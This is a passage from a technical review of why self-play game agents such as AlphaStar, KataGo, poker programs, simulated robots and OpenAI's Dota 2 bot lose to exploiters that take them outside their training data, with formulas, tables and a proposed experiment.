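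AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that are common in human play, but eventually preferred variations that were new to professionals. At any point, it trained only on its latest 500,000 games, out of 29 million in the longer run, so once it stopped playing a sequence, that sequence soon left the training data. If Master used the same window, the games from its most human-like phase also dropped out early.

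Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Strong self-play therefore differs from human play, and some positions common in human games are probably rare in self-play. The researchers did not count such positions or test whether AlphaGo Zero misjudged them.

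### AlphaStar's lasting penalty

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why new strategies are hard to discover through self-play in this game. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse if it builds aircraft before it can use them well, so training discourages aircraft. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed to show that aircraft are useful.

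AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During later games between agents, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. In many games, it also earned an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, defined partly by the first 20 buildings and units the player made. Human data therefore influenced which situations arose throughout training.

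A simplified version of the penalty shows what it can and cannot add. Let *h*(*a*) be the imitation network's probability for action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the agent's estimate of the result, and λ the strength of the penalty. In one common form, the agent chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from *h*. The best choice is

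$$\pi(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b h(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

Suppose humans choose between two actions, taking one 98% of the time and the other 2%, and the agent rates the less popular one 0.2 lower. Without a penalty, the agent would never take it. With λ = 0.1, the agent takes it about 0.28% of the time, or about once in every 360 games that reach this point. The situations that follow therefore stay in the training data, and the agent can find out whether its low rating was wrong.

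But the formula multiplies by *h*(*a*), so it also discourages actions that humans avoid. If humans take an action once in a million times, and the agent rates it 0.2 higher than every alternative, the agent takes it only about seven times in a million. A penalty like this widens coverage around human play and can narrow it elsewhere, while an exploiter remains free to take actions that humans avoid. AlphaStar's full training objective has other terms, so these numbers are only an illustration.

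Meta's programs for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and shifting alliances, also use a penalty for departing from human play. In Diplomacy and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, human data has the second purpose of helping an agent understand the people it needs to work with.

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data contributed to AlphaStar's strength. The tests used one map, one of the game's three factions for both sides, and no dedicated exploiters. In the table, each row from the third onwards keeps the uses of human data in the row above and adds another.

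| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no later training | 936 |
| Imitation, then training against other agents | 1,020 |
| Lasting penalty added | 1,400 |
| Rewards for following human strategies added | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. The big gap between the first row and the others therefore mostly shows that this agent hardly learned to play, which is a different problem from KataGo's.

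The last three rows are more relevant. After imitation, training against other agents added only 84 points by itself but 464 points with the lasting penalty. This fits the idea that early human training loses much of its influence unless something preserves it. However, the penalty might also have made learning more stable, and the test did not measure how varied the games were.

The test opponents also favoured agents trained on human data. They included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as attacking early with flying units, and 40 agents from AlphaStar's full training, which relied on human games. An agent with a high rating can handle opponents like these, but an exploiter might play quite differently.

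### Exploiters inside AlphaStar's training

AlphaStar also trained against dedicated exploiters, in a growing pool of agents called a league. The *main agents*, which were meant to become the final players, played against current and past members of the league. *Main exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and *league exploiters* trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The full run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

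In the simplified tests, the main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 when Vinyals and colleagues added main exploiters, and to 1,824 when they also added league exploiters. A second measure compared whole leagues, with each league using its best mixture of agents against the others, and the score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The exploiters improved AlphaStar considerably even though it already had all the human data, so human games had not prepared it for every strategy an opponent could find.

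Another test showed that an overall rating can hide weaknesses. Agents trained only by self-play were rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of agents that also trained against past versions. But their win rate against the past version they beat least often averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the others.

AlphaStar's exploiters were also tied to human play. After a main exploiter joined the league, training reset it to the imitation network, and league exploiters had a 25% chance of the same reset. Wang and colleagues instead started their exploiters from random parameters. An exploiter that always restarts from human play may be less likely to find a plan that people don't already know.

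The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study one agent over many games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. A stronger test would freeze a final agent and train a new exploiter against it without the reset to human play.

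### Starting self-play from human positions

A program can also start self-play games from positions in human games. These positions keep influencing training for as long as the developers use them, whatever moves the network has come to prefer. KataGo trained this way for a week on the Igo Hatsuyoron problem, with many games starting from positions in human solutions. Only the starting positions come from people, since the current network plays the rest of each game and so determines the result that enters the data.

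Training on human games should work well for positions that people often reach but self-play avoids, which may include some lines of the Flying Dagger opening. It should help less with large loops, because they are rare in human records too.

At Wu's upper estimate of 0.1%, at most 160 of the 160,000 games that AlphaGo learned from would contain an unsafe large loop. At the 0.007% rate calculated earlier from the professional cases, about 11 would. The true number could differ, since these were amateur games and more than a third of them gave one player a head start. But amateurs would have to produce such loops far more often than professionals for the games to contain many of them.

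Starting many self-play games from random human positions would hardly solve the problem. Suppose that 10% of the games start this way, that 0.1% of the human games contain an unsafe large loop, and that the loop is on the board for a fifth of the game. Then 0.002% of all self-play games (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2) would start with such a loop on the board. KataGo started 0.08% of its games from its first seeded positions, 40 times that share.

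Human games might still help indirectly if they contain other unusual fights that teach the network a better way to judge groups, which could carry over to loops. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training make this less likely, since many examples of some loops did not teach the network to handle all the others. However, those examples came from a few exploiters, and human games are more varied.

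### Training histories of the vulnerable Go programs

The available evidence doesn't allow a comparison between programs that learned from human games and programs that didn't. If human data protected against cyclic attacks, the programs that learned from it should be harder to beat this way.

| Program | Human games in training | Evidence on cyclic groups |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master | Yes, before self-play | No published test |
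| AlphaGo Zero | No | No published test |
| KataGo (2022 network) | Mainly self-play, with some custom starting positions | Loses to cyclic attacks |
| Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo | No, they follow the AlphaZero method | Misjudge loops and lose to cyclic attacks |
| FineArt, Sai | Not established | Players report successful attacks |
| Golaxy | Not established | Misjudges some constructed positions |

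DeepMind has not released any version of AlphaGo, so outside researchers cannot train an exploiter against it. The evidence that Golaxy, a Chinese program, fails is a video of test positions, which does not show that an opponent could reach them in a game. Nobody seems to have published enough about the training of FineArt, Golaxy and Sai to determine whether human games influenced the versions that failed.

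Even if one of these programs had first been trained on human games, its failure would be little evidence about whether a lasting penalty or human starting positions widen coverage, because later self-play could have removed most of the human influence. This seems to have happened to AlphaGo's improved network in a single day.

KataGo also has a separate network trained to imitate human players of different strengths. No one appears to have published a test of it on cyclic positions. An easy test would be to run the network on Wang and colleagues' pairs of boards, in which a small change breaks a loop without materially changing the fight. If its evaluation also changed sharply between the two boards, training on human games would not have been enough to prevent the error. If it did not, researchers would still need to check that the network judged both boards correctly, since a weak network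 could misjudge them equally.

### A controlled test

No published experiment appears to have trained the same Go network with and without human games and then trained a new exploiter against each version. Such an experiment could compare five training methods, with the same network design and total compute:

1. self-play from random parameters, with every game starting from the empty board;
2. training on human games, followed by ordinary self-play;
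3. the same, with a lasting penalty for departing from human moves;
4. self-play from random parameters, with a fixed share of games starting from human positions;
5. the same share of games starting from positions in the program's own earlier games.

The fifth method is needed because Trudeau and Bowling's results suggest that starting in the middle of a game can help by itself. If the fourth method did no better than the fifth, the benefit would not come from the human positions in particular. The researchers should train several networks with each method, since a single run might be unusually strong or weak.

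They should also count the unsafe large loops in each set of training games. Another version of the fourth method could leave out all human games that contain such loops. If its networks still resisted cyclic attacks, the general variety of human play would have helped, even without human examples of these loops.

Each finished network would then face its own exploiter, trained from random parameters with the same budget. Reusing one exploiter would be unfair, because it might fail only because it predicts a new victim's moves badly. The main result would be how much compute the exploiter needs to win half its games at several levels of search. Human data could also make the victim stronger or weaker overall, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with networks of equal playing strength.

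The full experiment would need about 27,860 GPU-days. Two networks for each of the five methods would need 5,630 if each took 563, as the transformer did. Ten exploiters would need 22,230 if each took 2,223, as the original exploiter did. Smaller networks would need less compute, and they might be sufficient because Tseng and colleagues found that the weakness to loops appears early in training. A smaller board would save more compute, but most human records are of games on the full board.

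If the exploiters needed much more compute to beat the networks trained with human games but still won by capturing large loops, the human data would have made the weakness harder to exploit without removing it. If the exploiters won in some other way, the human games might have corrected how the networks judge loops while leaving other weaknesses.

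## Bet sizes outside a poker program's game tree

In no-limit poker, a player may bet almost any number of chips, so programmers remove most bet sizes and train the program on the smaller game that remains. They therefore choose in advance what the program won't practise, whereas researchers had to discover that KataGo's training lacked loops of stones in danger of capture. An opponent can take the poker program outside its training data with a single bet of a size that was removed.

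### The smaller game

Most of this research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. When acting, a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet), or bet more. If nobody folds, the better hand wins the pot.

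Before each hand, one player pays a forced bet, the big blind, and the other pays half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand on average.

The game has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points when the rules fix all bet sizes and more than 10<sup>160</sup> when bets have no limit. In a 2015 match between a program and professionals, the opening raise alone could be any whole number from 200 to 20,000 chips.

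*Action abstraction* shrinks the game by keeping only a few actions at each decision point. This loses little if the removed bet sizes are close to the remaining ones. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) points out that a program with $20,000 to bet gains hardly anything by distinguishing $99 from $101. But the gaps are usually much wider. One common abstraction allows only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and going all-in (betting all one's chips).

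Longer lists of bet sizes still have wide gaps. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, could open the betting on the river with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, or all-in. According to *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021), Libratus's model of its opponent included only 0.35, 0.65 and 1 times the pot, plus all-in. Such programs usually also merge similar hands and play them identically, which is called *card abstraction*.

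The usual way to learn a strategy for the smaller game is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). It is a form of self-play, as Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack*, because the strategy repeatedly adapts to itself. A decision point *I* consists of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. For each action *a*, CFR adds up how much better the player would have done by always choosing *a* there:

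$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v^t(I,a) - v^t(I)\right]$$

Here *v<sup>t</sup>*(*I*) is the value of the strategy in round *t*, and *v<sup>t</sup>*(*I*, *a*) is its value if the player takes action *a* at *I* and then follows the strategy. CFR weights both values by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to *I*. It leaves out the probability of the player's own actions leading there, which is why the method is called counterfactual.

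In the next round, the player chooses each action in proportion to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If the totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, the player calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. The average of the strategies from all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game.

Basic CFR evaluates every listed action in every iteration, even those it currently never chooses. It can therefore return to a bet it wrongly rejected, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop examining a move it once underrated. But CFR calculates no regret for a bet missing from the list, so that bet's probability stays at zero however long training lasts.

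### Four translation rules

A bet that is missing from the list is an *off-tree action*. The program has no strategy for responding to it, so it needs a rule for treating the bet as a listed one, which is called *action translation*. Let *x* be the opponent's bet, and let *A* and *B* be the nearest listed sizes below and above it, all as fractions of the pot.

The simplest rule treats a bet outside the tree as the numerically closest size in the tree. In an auction example from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), a program treats a bid of $150 as $200. The rule works badly when the sizes in the tree are far apart. If the only sizes are a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet of 100 times the pot, the program treats a bet of 40 times the pot as a pot-sized bet.

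The geometric rule compares ratios instead of differences, so the border lies at √(*AB*). In the last example, this moves the border from 50.5 to 10 times the pot, and the program now treats the bet of 40 times the pot as all-in. Between half the pot and the full pot, the border moves from 0.75 to 0.707 times the pot. Early programs to use this rule included Tartanian, which Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen describe in *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player*.

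Both rules have a sharp border that an opponent can exploit. In 2009, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, proposed choosing between the two sizes at random, with these weights:

$$w_A = \frac{A/x - A/B}{1 - A/B}, \qquad w_B = \frac{x/B - A/B}{1 - A/B}$$

The program treats the bet as *A* with probability *w<sub>A</sub>*/(*w<sub>A</sub>* + *w<sub>B</sub>*). For *A* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and *x* = 0.75, the weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so this probability is 0.4.

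The pseudo-harmonic rule also randomises, but with a different probability of choosing *A*. Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced it in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* in 2013:

$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

In the same example, the probability is (0.25 × 1.5)/(0.5 × 1.75) = 0.43.

A simple betting game shows where the formula comes from. One player has either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal probability, and can bet *x* into a pot of 1. The opponent cannot see which it is and must call or fold. A bluff wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses *x* if the opponent calls, so bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + *x*). A program that responds correctly to *A* and *B* therefore needs a mixture that satisfies

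$$\frac{f(x)}{1+A} + \frac{1-f(x)}{1+B} = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

Solving this for *f*(*x*) gives the pseudo-harmonic formula. With the sizes above, the program calls 57.1% of the time, which is exactly right for a bet of 0.75.

Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, lists properties that a sensible rule should have when it maps a bet to one of the two nearest listed sizes, *A* and *B*. It should map a listed bet to itself and choose *A* less often as the bet approaches *B*. Its choices should not depend on the units used, and small changes in the bet or the listed sizes should have only small effects. None of the earlier rules in serious use had all these properties. A rule can have them all and still be highly exploitable, as happens when the probability of choosing *A* falls linearly as the bet moves from *A* to *B*.

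### How a misread bet loses money

Suppose a program's game tree includes half-pot and pot-sized bets, and the program uses the geometric rule. The opponent bets 70 chips into a pot of 100, just below the border between the two sizes, so the program responds as if the bet were 50.

In the simple betting game, the program now calls with 66.7% of its hands when it should call with 58.8%. It also misjudges which hands can call profitably. Calling 50 to win a final pot of 200 breaks even if the hand wins 25% of the time, while calling 70 to win a final pot of 240 requires 29.2%. A hand that wins 27% of the time would gain an average of 4 chips by calling the smaller bet but lose an average of 5.2 by calling the larger one.

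The opponent can profit from both sides of the border by betting 70 with a winning hand and 71 with a losing one. The program calls the bet of 70 too often, but it treats 71 as a pot-sized bet and calls only half the time. The opponent then earns an average of 146.7 chips with winning hands and 14.5 with losing hands, or 80.6 overall. If the program responded correctly to bets of 70, the overall average would be 70.6.

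Schnizlein and colleagues point out that an opponent can use this attack knowing little about the program's strategy except that it treats two bets as the same. They developed a method that could accurately estimate a program's borders within 100 hands.

The pseudo-harmonic rule prevents this attack in the simple game because it produces the right calling frequency for every bet between the listed sizes. In a full poker hand, the players may continue betting after a call. The program then chooses its actions using the wrong pot size, and later bets can increase the error.

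This happened to Claudico, which used the pseudo-harmonic rule in its 2015 match against four leading professionals. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a hand in which Claudico mistakenly folded an ace and a four after investing nearly half or more of its 20,000 chips. Calling required about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the opponent's actual pair of nines. But an earlier translation had mapped the opponent's raise to a smaller one, so Claudico was using a strategy for a hand in which it had invested only about 7,000 chips.

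In the other hand, the opponent made a raise slightly smaller than any on Claudico's list. There was only about a 3% chance that Claudico would treat the raise as a call, but it did. It later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. When Ganzfried reviewed the log files with Doug Polk, one of the professionals, they agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size that Claudico's strategy assumed.

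Claudico lost the match by about 92 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. Polk considered translation its biggest weakness, but Ganzfried also identified a problem with how it chose hands for large bluffs. The match doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss.

### Measured losses

Schnizlein and colleagues tested translation with a program whose game tree included only pot-sized and all-in bets. They played the same learned strategy with the geometric rule and with the randomised rule. Each player started with $1,000, and the big blind was $2. The table shows what several opponents won or lost per hand.

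| Opponent | Against geometric rule | Against randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses bets near the borders, ignores its cards | +$27.01 | −$5.66 |
| Bets larger with strong hands, smaller with others | +$5.42 | +$1.50 |
| Bets smaller with strong hands, larger with others | −$5.16 | −$0.95 |
| Uses 75% of the pot instead of the full pot | +$0.01 | +$0.07 |
| Uses 125% of the pot instead of the full pot | −$0.01 | −$0.02 |

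The first opponent's result is remarkable because the opponent never looked at its cards. It called until the flop, then made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, which was about $63 with $4 in the pot and $998 left in each stack. If the program called, the pot grew to $130, but the program followed a strategy for a $12 pot. On the turn, the opponent made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in, about $349. The program folded far too often because it treated this bet as an all-in for a tiny pot. A player who folded every hand would have lost only $1.50 per hand.

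The last two opponents also used off-tree bets, but they didn't choose them to exploit translation, and their results were close to zero. Missing bet sizes do far more harm against an opponent that picks the ones the program handles worst. A program with the same sort of fixed translation had finished first in the previous year's computer poker competition.

Schnizlein and colleagues also used Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and a one-chip ante that is small enough to compute an exact best response. The randomised rule made the program less exploitable with all eight lists of bets they tested. With only the all-in bet, its exploitability fell from 1.40 to 0.735 chips per hand, averaged over both seats. With half-pot, pot-sized and double-pot bets added, it fell from 0.455 to 0.32.

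A longer list of bet sizes didn't always help. With the randomised rule, adding a pot-sized bet to a list that contained only all-in raised exploitability from 0.735 to 0.925. Sandholm explains that a strategy for a smaller game assumes the opponent stays within that game. A more detailed version can therefore produce a strategy that is better under this assumption but worse when the opponent leaves the smaller game. Ganzfried and Sandholm also found cases where a program improved when its list included a poor bet and left out an optimal one.

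For the full game, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, designed an exploiter called *local best response*. It can query the victim's strategy for every possible hand, and uses the answers to update the probability of each hand the victim may hold. It then compares its own options by looking one action ahead and assuming that neither player bets again. If there is nothing to call, the value of betting *a* into a pot of *P* is

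$$U(a) = q\,P + (1-q)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)\,a\right]$$

where *q* is the probability that the victim folds and *w* is the exploiter's chance of winning if the victim calls. The exploiter chooses the option with the highest value. As with any exploiter, a true best response would win at least as much.

The table gives its winnings in mbb per hand. It could only check or call in the first two betting rounds, because its short-sighted calculation otherwise led it to bet too early. In the last two rounds, it could make either only pot-sized and all-in bets or 56 different bets.

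| Victim | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that does not merge hands | −536 | 2,403 |

The first four programs had all played in the annual computer poker competition. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in 2016, when less than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three. Yet Lisý and Bowling's exploiter won thousands of mbb per hand from each of them, several times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

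For the competition programs, Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that these losses came mainly from card abstraction, though *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes them to translation. Against Hyperborean 2014, the exploiter won 4,789 mbb per hand using only bets on that program's list, slightly more than it won using all 56 bets. The program had trained with the listed bets but still lost because it played different hands as if they were the same.

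The last program is a cleaner test of missing bets because it distinguished all hands but included only pot-sized and all-in bets. A true best response restricted to those bets could win just 90 mbb per hand. With 56 bets, the exploiter won 2,403 against fixed translation and 1,981 against randomised translation. With only five sizes (the minimum bet, 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, and all-in), it still won 1,849 against fixed translation. The program's strategy was the same throughout, so the increase came from bets outside its game tree.

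### Solving the actual hand

A program can avoid translation by calculating a new strategy after an unexpected bet, using the real bet and pot. This is called *subgame solving*, and the subgame is the rest of the hand. Claudico already did this on the river, and Polk thought it played best there.

In poker, the right response to a bet depends on which hands the opponent would bet with, whereas a Go program can analyse the current position without knowing why the opponent allowed it. The simplest kind of subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the original strategy so far and calculates the probability of each hand from that. But the original strategy never makes an off-tree bet with any hand, so the program can't calculate the probabilities this way after one. It has to use the probabilities for a bet size in the tree or make another assumption, and an opponent can exploit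 a wrong assumption.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the danger with a coin game. Player 1 sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails, then either sells it or plays on. Selling earns player 1 $0.50 if the coin is heads and loses $0.50 if it is tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 either guesses the side or forfeits and pays $1. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

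Suppose the original strategy has player 1 play on with 75% of heads and 50% of tails, while player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Player 1's best response earns $0.50 on average. When player 1 plays on, the coin is heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60%. If player 2 trusts this figure and solves only the rest of the game, it will always guess heads. Player 1 can then earn $0.75 on average by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, so solving the subgame has made player 2 more exploitable.

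*Safe* subgame solving prevents this by limiting what the opponent can earn with each possible hand. In the coin game, player 1 could earn $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails by playing on against the original strategy, and a safe solution must not raise either amount. If player 2 stops forfeiting and guesses heads with probability *p*, player 1 earns 1 − 2*p* dollars with heads and 2*p* − 1 with tails, so any *p* from 0.5 to 0.75 is safe. Player 2 is still exploitable within these limits, because they don't account for the $0.50 that player 1 gives up by not selling heads. Brown and Sandholm's improved method includes what player 1 could have earned by selling. Player 2 can then guess heads only 25% of the time, which reduces player 1's best average result to zero if the values for selling are correct.

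For an off-tree bet, the solver looks for a response that leaves the opponent no better off than a listed action would have. *Nested* solving repeats this calculation as the hand continues, so an off-tree raise on the flop doesn't leave the program with the wrong pot size on the river. Brown and Sandholm report that this approach significantly outperforms translation and that repeating it through the hand makes the program far less exploitable. Libratus used these techniques when it became the first program to beat top professionals at this form of poker.

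The DeepStack program solves a new subgame before each action. It keeps the probabilities of its own possible hands and an upper limit on what the opponent can earn with each hand. An opponent's bet changes neither, so DeepStack needs no translation and makes no assumption about which hands the opponent would bet with. It beat professional players by a statistically significant margin over 44,000 hands. Moravčík and colleagues also found it much harder to exploit than programs that solve a smaller game in advance. DeepStack differs from those programs in other ways, including how it handles cards, so we cannot credit this improvement to its treatment of off-tree bets alone.

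Subgame solving still relies on a short list of future bet sizes. DeepStack considers only two or three sizes besides all-in when it looks ahead, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee doesn't hold under this restriction. If an omitted bet is better than every listed one, the opponent may gain by making it even against a perfect response. In the simple betting game, for example, a player who can only bet half the pot earns an average of 66.7% of the pot against correct play, while betting 0.7 of the pot earns 70.6%. A program that left out the larger bet would have overrated its position before facing it, and the right response would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

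### Choosing which sizes to keep

Brown and Sandholm's *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* describes a circular problem. The game is too large to solve without first choosing a few actions to include, but it is hard to know which actions matter before solving it. One answer is to adjust the bet sizes while solving the smaller game. Sandholm's review describes a method that is guaranteed to find the best sizes if the problem has a suitable mathematical shape.

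*RL-CFR* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose the bet sizes for each situation, then solves the resulting game by CFR. Over 100,000 hands, it beat a method that chose the most promising of three fixed lists by 21 mbb per hand, with a third of the running time. This is a useful gain, since professionals commonly aim to win about 50 mbb per hand from weaker opponents. But beating another program doesn't show that it is harder to exploit, as the results of the closely matched competition programs show.

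### Why the remedy is easier in poker

Any bet size missing from a poker program's list was left out of its training, and an opponent can make such a bet in a single turn. Schnizlein and colleagues could therefore write their exploiters by hand, whereas Wang and colleagues had to train a network to discover cyclic attacks in Go, which take many moves to set up.

The missing bets also have a general remedy, because a subgame solver can start from any bet, even one it has never seen. KataGo's search likewise starts from the actual board, but that is not enough when its value estimates are wrong. DeepStack's solver also relies on a neural network to estimate the values of later positions. Its guarantee applies before the list of bets is shortened, and it requires the error of every value the solver uses, not just the average error, to stay below a fixed limit.

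Moravčík and colleagues trained that network on randomly generated situations rather than positions from self-play. They generated 10 million situations on the turn and 1 million on the flop, with random cards, pot sizes and probabilities for each player's hands, and solved them to obtain the target values. A bet that self-play would never make can therefore still lead to a pot size that the network has trained on. This method is harder to use in Go, because randomly placed stones would rarely form a large loop with a meaningful fight around it, and nobody could calculate the correct result of most full-board positions.

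## Unfamiliar opponents in robotics, Dota 2 and cooperative games

Go and poker players choose from a list of legal moves, but the opponent in a simulated wrestling match can put its body into endlessly many positions. Self-play may produce only the positions that have helped an agent win.

### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Before the work on KataGo, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained exploiters against simulated robots. The victims were publicly available agents trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each victim's network receives data about the victim's own body and the positions of the opponent's joints, and outputs movements directly, without search. The fault to look for is therefore a bad movement rather than a wrong value estimate.

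The exploiters trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. They received a reward only for winning and had no access to the victims' parameters.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47% of its games, while an exploiter won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. An exploiter playing goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out also won without standing up.

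In sumo, a robot that falls loses immediately, so the exploiter knelt in the centre of the ring. One of the three human-shaped victims fell over in 88% of games as it tried to tackle the exploiter. Against the other two, the exploiter won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents. It did badly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the exploiter having only 15 joint positions, instead of 24, with which to influence the victim's input. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

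A masking experiment tested whether the exploiter was physically blocking the runner. The "masked" runner always saw the exploiter's body in the same typical starting position, whatever the exploiter did.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% at most |

Masking the runner's observations of its opponent's body made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the exploiter. The exploiter therefore won through those observations, and the runner could easily have won by ignoring them.

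A second test measured how unusual these games were for the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations per time step, over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the activations *x* from games against one ordinary opponent:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

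Each of the 20 clusters has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, a centre *μ<sub>k</sub>* and a spread *Σ<sub>k</sub>*. A low value of *p*(*x*) means the network rarely produces activations like *x* in ordinary games. The exploiter's games had the lowest likelihood. Games against other ordinary opponents were usually almost as likely as new games against the original opponent.

This is the most direct evidence that an exploiter takes a network outside its usual range, but it doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the losses. An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely as the exploiter's, yet it won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, as did an opponent that never moved its joints. In the penalty shoot-out, these two won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Most victims can therefore handle unfamiliar opponents unless training has selected behaviour that misleads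 them. In sumo between human-shaped players, even other ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random one's.

The model also compares the exploiter's games with games against a single trained opponent, not with the victim's whole training history. Opponents from early in training presumably fell over often, so the victim's training data may have included fallen bodies. The network also receives data about the victim's own body, so the victim's stumbling may have caused some of the unusual activations, rather than the reverse. Comparing only the moments before the victim loses its balance would help to separate these two possibilities.

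Retraining provides some evidence about the cause. After further training against the exploiter, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. New exploiters then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first exploiter had beaten the original runner, by lying on the ground and tripping them. In Go, by contrast, the exploiters that beat KataGo's retrained networks usually went back to capturing loops. The robots' retraining may have repaired a broader weakness, or tripping may have been easier to learn.

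### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, each player controls a hero who fights, gains levels and buys items. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, which towers protect. OpenAI's first bot played one-on-one and learned mainly by self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, six games to none. At a tournament the same month, visitors played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it by any means.

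They found three methods that worked:

- luring newly arrived creeps into a chase, until dozens were following the player around the map and the bot's tower slowly wore down;
- buying two particular items that made the player's hero much faster at the start, which allowed an early kill;
- hitting the bot with three to five spells in quick succession while it was still at level 1.

The first method fits the coverage explanation best, since a bot trained to win against its copies probably had little experience of such chases. The third required great skill and may have worked simply because the human played well. OpenAI says that situations very different from those the bot had seen could confuse it, but did not publish how often these situations arose in training.

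One gap in the training of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot is known because OpenAI allowed only a few dozen combinations of items. The professional player Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, which no training opponent had done. This took the bot outside its training at once, much like a bet size that is missing from a poker program's list. OpenAI added the combination, and two days later the bot beat another top player 10–0. But the bot had also changed in other ways, and OpenAI did not report a test against the early wand.

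Self-play corrected another weakness without outside help. A new version of the bot began losing a lot of health at the start of games, because it had learned to bait its copies into attacking. With more training, the copies learned to counter this. Baiting had arisen in self-play, so the training data contained the positions needed to learn the counter.

Strange tactics did not always work. One player tried and failed to distract the bot by attacking with his courier, a unit that normally delivers items.

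### OpenAI Five's public games

OpenAI Five, the successor, controlled a full team of five heroes and trained for ten months (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, with randomised heroes and items to make the games more varied.

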